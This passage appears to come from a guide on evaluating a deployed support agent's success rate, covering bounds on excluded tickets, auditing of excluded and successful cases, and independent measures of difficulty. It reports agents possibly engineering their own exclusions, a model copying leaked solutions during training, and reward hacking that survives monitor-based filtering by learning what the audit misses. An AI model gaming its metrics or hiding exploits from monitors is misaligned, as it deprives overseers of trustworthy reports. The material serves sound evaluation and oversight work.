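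The operator can bound the effect of the exclusions by counting every excluded ticket as a failure, then counting every one as a success. If 3% of tickets are excluded and the agent solves 80% of the rest, its success rate on all tickets is between 77.6% and 80.6%. If the operator would make the same decision at both ends of this range, the exclusions do not affect the decision.

The operator should also audit the excluded cases, for example by rerunning a random sample of 50 under normal conditions. If random outages caused the exclusions, the agent should solve about 40 of them, matching its 80% success rate on other tickets. If it solves only 15, most of the excluded tickets were ones it would have failed anyway, and the agent may have caused the exclusions.

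Successful cases need auditing too. *Maco-RL* reports that in one early training run, the model copied from leaked solutions in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. An audit of only failures and exclusions could have missed most of this copying.

As with a control variate, the operator has to measure difficulty independently of the agent. Someone can rate each ticket before the agent replies, or the operator can use the success rate of a frozen copy of the agent on the same ticket. If a customer writes again about the same problem, the new message should count as part of the original ticket, so that the agent's own mistakes are not counted as a harder workload.

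The operator should keep some of these audits out of training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that penalising or filtering out the attempts flagged by a monitor reduced the reward hacking that the monitor could detect, but left high rates of hacking it could not detect. If every audit result feeds back into the reward, the number of detected exploits may fall only because the system has learned which ones the audit misses.
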